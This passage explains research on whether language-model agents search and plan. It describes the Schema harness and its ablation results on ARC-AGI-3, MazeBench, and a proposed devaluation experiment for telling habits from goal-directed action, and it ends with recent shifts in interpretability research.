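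By 2026, harder tests required the agent to discover the rules for itself. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of visual games that come without instructions. DiG-bench is similar but uses strings of letters, numbers and symbols. Zeng and colleagues list scores for models playing without extra tools. Claude Opus 5 won 71.4% of the DiG-bench games but only 40% of those in the two hardest tiers, although at least one person had solved every game on a first attempt. On ARC-AGI-3 games that the organisers keep private, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% and GPT-6 Astra 62.7%, on a scale where 100% matches people playing for the first time. Astra scored 99.9% with a different set-up around the model.

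Low scores on these games could come from poor exploration, poor memory or poor planning.

### Schema: search inside a program the model wrote

Schema, which Zeng and colleagues built for such games, separates these abilities. It is a *harness*, the software around a language model that stores its work and gives it tools. An agent using Schema works roughly like this:

1. The model writes a program that takes the current situation and an action and predicts what will happen next.
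2. The harness replays all the recorded moves through the program and lists its wrong predictions, and the model revises it.
3. The model sets a target and chooses a search method, such as A*. The harness searches inside the program, which costs no moves in the real game.
4. The harness carries out the plan one move at a time. If a prediction fails, it drops the rest of the plan and reports the surprise to the model.

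The model can use these tools in any order. In one game, its program predicted that a key would stay orange, but the key turned blue. This was the program's only error in 139 moves. The model added the missing rule, and the revised program predicted all 139 correctly. The harness then ran a breadth-first search, which tries shorter plans before longer ones. The search reached 795 different situations and found a 15-move plan that completed the level.

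The model can request a route to the end of the level, to a point along the way, or to a situation that would test a rule it is uncertain about.

Zeng and colleagues tested Schema on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. An agent that takes twice as many moves as people do on a level gets a quarter of the credit for that level. Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% in Claude Code, a general tool for writing and running programs, and 99.2% in Schema. In Schema it won all 25 games, compared with 14 in Claude Code, and used 57% as many moves as people did. The model's training data ended in January 2026 and the games came out in March, so it could not have memorised their solutions.

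The researchers also removed parts of Schema to see what each contributed, using Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest games.

| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Rules written in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No replay of past moves | 62.3% |
| No search tools | 59.2% |
| No checking of predictions while acting | 52.4% |

Search mattered, but noticing when a plan had gone wrong mattered more. One agent without the checks assumed that it could reuse refuelling stations. It made another 42 moves after its first wrong prediction, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy. Wentworth's definition of general-purpose search doesn't include noticing such failures, which an agent needs to do in a world it doesn't yet understand.

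A program also keeps what the agent has learned in a form that a search can reuse. In MazeBench, a three-dimensional maze of 256 rooms, GPT-6 Astra learned after about 2,600 moves that a player on ice slides until something stops them. About 25,000 moves later, it reached a new ice maze. By then the harness had condensed the model's working text at least 20 times, but the rule was still in the program. After the model added the new room's layout, A* found a 38-move route to a gem, and every prediction along the way was correct.

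### Whose search is it?

In Schema, ordinary software tries out moves and compares where they lead. The language model supplies the simulated world, the target, the method and the limits on the search. The system as a whole therefore performs the search, and its success is poor evidence that the network searches internally. The same is true of Leela, whose separate search program finds moves that the network alone rejects.

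The model still has a much larger role than Leela's network. A* can't search an unknown game until someone describes the game, just as the General Problem Solver needed people to list the actions and fill in its table. Here the model provides that description. It could also write a search program without Schema, because Claude Code lets it write and run any program. But Fable 5 scored 40 points lower with Claude Code than with Schema, so a model that can build a search doesn't necessarily use one reliably.

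By Wentworth's definition, the system as a whole has general-purpose search, because it accepts any target that the model can express as a test on simulated situations, in any game that the model can simulate. This range of targets is broader than that of A* on a road map, which accepts only destinations. The system's behavior is also consistent with the lookup table theory, since code for A* is common in training data and a model could recall a familiar search procedure and use it to solve an unfamiliar problem.

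Someone could easily retarget such a system for one plan by replacing the target in a search request. But the model chooses the target after that, which is the difficulty Rohin Shah raised about retargeting a search that serves some other part of a system. The search program and its current target are enough to predict the agent's next few moves, while predicting its later targets requires knowing how the model responds to its instructions and to what it finds.

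### Devaluation for a language-model agent

The test psychologists use to separate habits from goal-directed action could help distinguish planning from fixed strategies. In November 2026, Schulz and Scheuber proposed a version for language-model agents in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, but they have not run it. They are interested in compulsive behaviour, where people repeat an action despite its unwanted consequences.

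The experiment would start with identical copies of an agent, which animal studies cannot do. Each copy learns by reward which response to give to each cue. For example, one command might earn gold and another silver. One copy trains briefly and another for a long time. The experimenters then make gold worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling each copy that gold no longer has value. They then test each copy without feedback to see whether it still works for gold.

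If it does, there are two explanations to distinguish. The agent may know too little about what reward each response earns, or a strong habit may override what it knows.

| | Weak knowledge of outcomes | Excess habit |
|---|---|---|
| When does it keep working for gold? | After brief or long training | Only after long training |
| Does it know which response earns gold? | Poorly | Yes |
| What if researchers silence the path from cue to response? | It keeps working for gold | It stops |

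Unlike a rat, a language model has learned from texts about habits, so it might keep responding after long training because that is how texts describe habitual behaviour. Schulz and Scheuber suggest giving an untrained copy a written account of the training to see whether it behaves the same way, and asking models from other developers to predict the result. If those models predict it correctly, the behaviour can't distinguish a habit from a continuation of familiar text. They reviewed 43 studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or induced comparable states in them, and found none on a text-trained model that had used a test to rule out continuation of familiar text.

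They therefore rely most on silencing the path from cue to response. Because the agent reads the same text before and after, any change in its behaviour must come from the change inside the network. As with animals, though, an agent that stops working for gold may be using stored predictions instead of searching.

Silencing a path also requires finding it, and in some networks the habitual and goal-directed parts may not be separate. Researchers have become less ambitious about mapping networks completely. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had mainly aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but was now focusing more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

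Some researchers are more hopeful. As the Hindustan Times reported in *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire examined 500 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, and estimated that about 70% had one main meaning. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubted that this would lead to a complete picture, because a neuron with an obvious meaning can do something quite different in combination with others. The devaluation experiment requires only one path that researchers can find and switch off without damaging the rest of the agent, which is much less than a complete picture.
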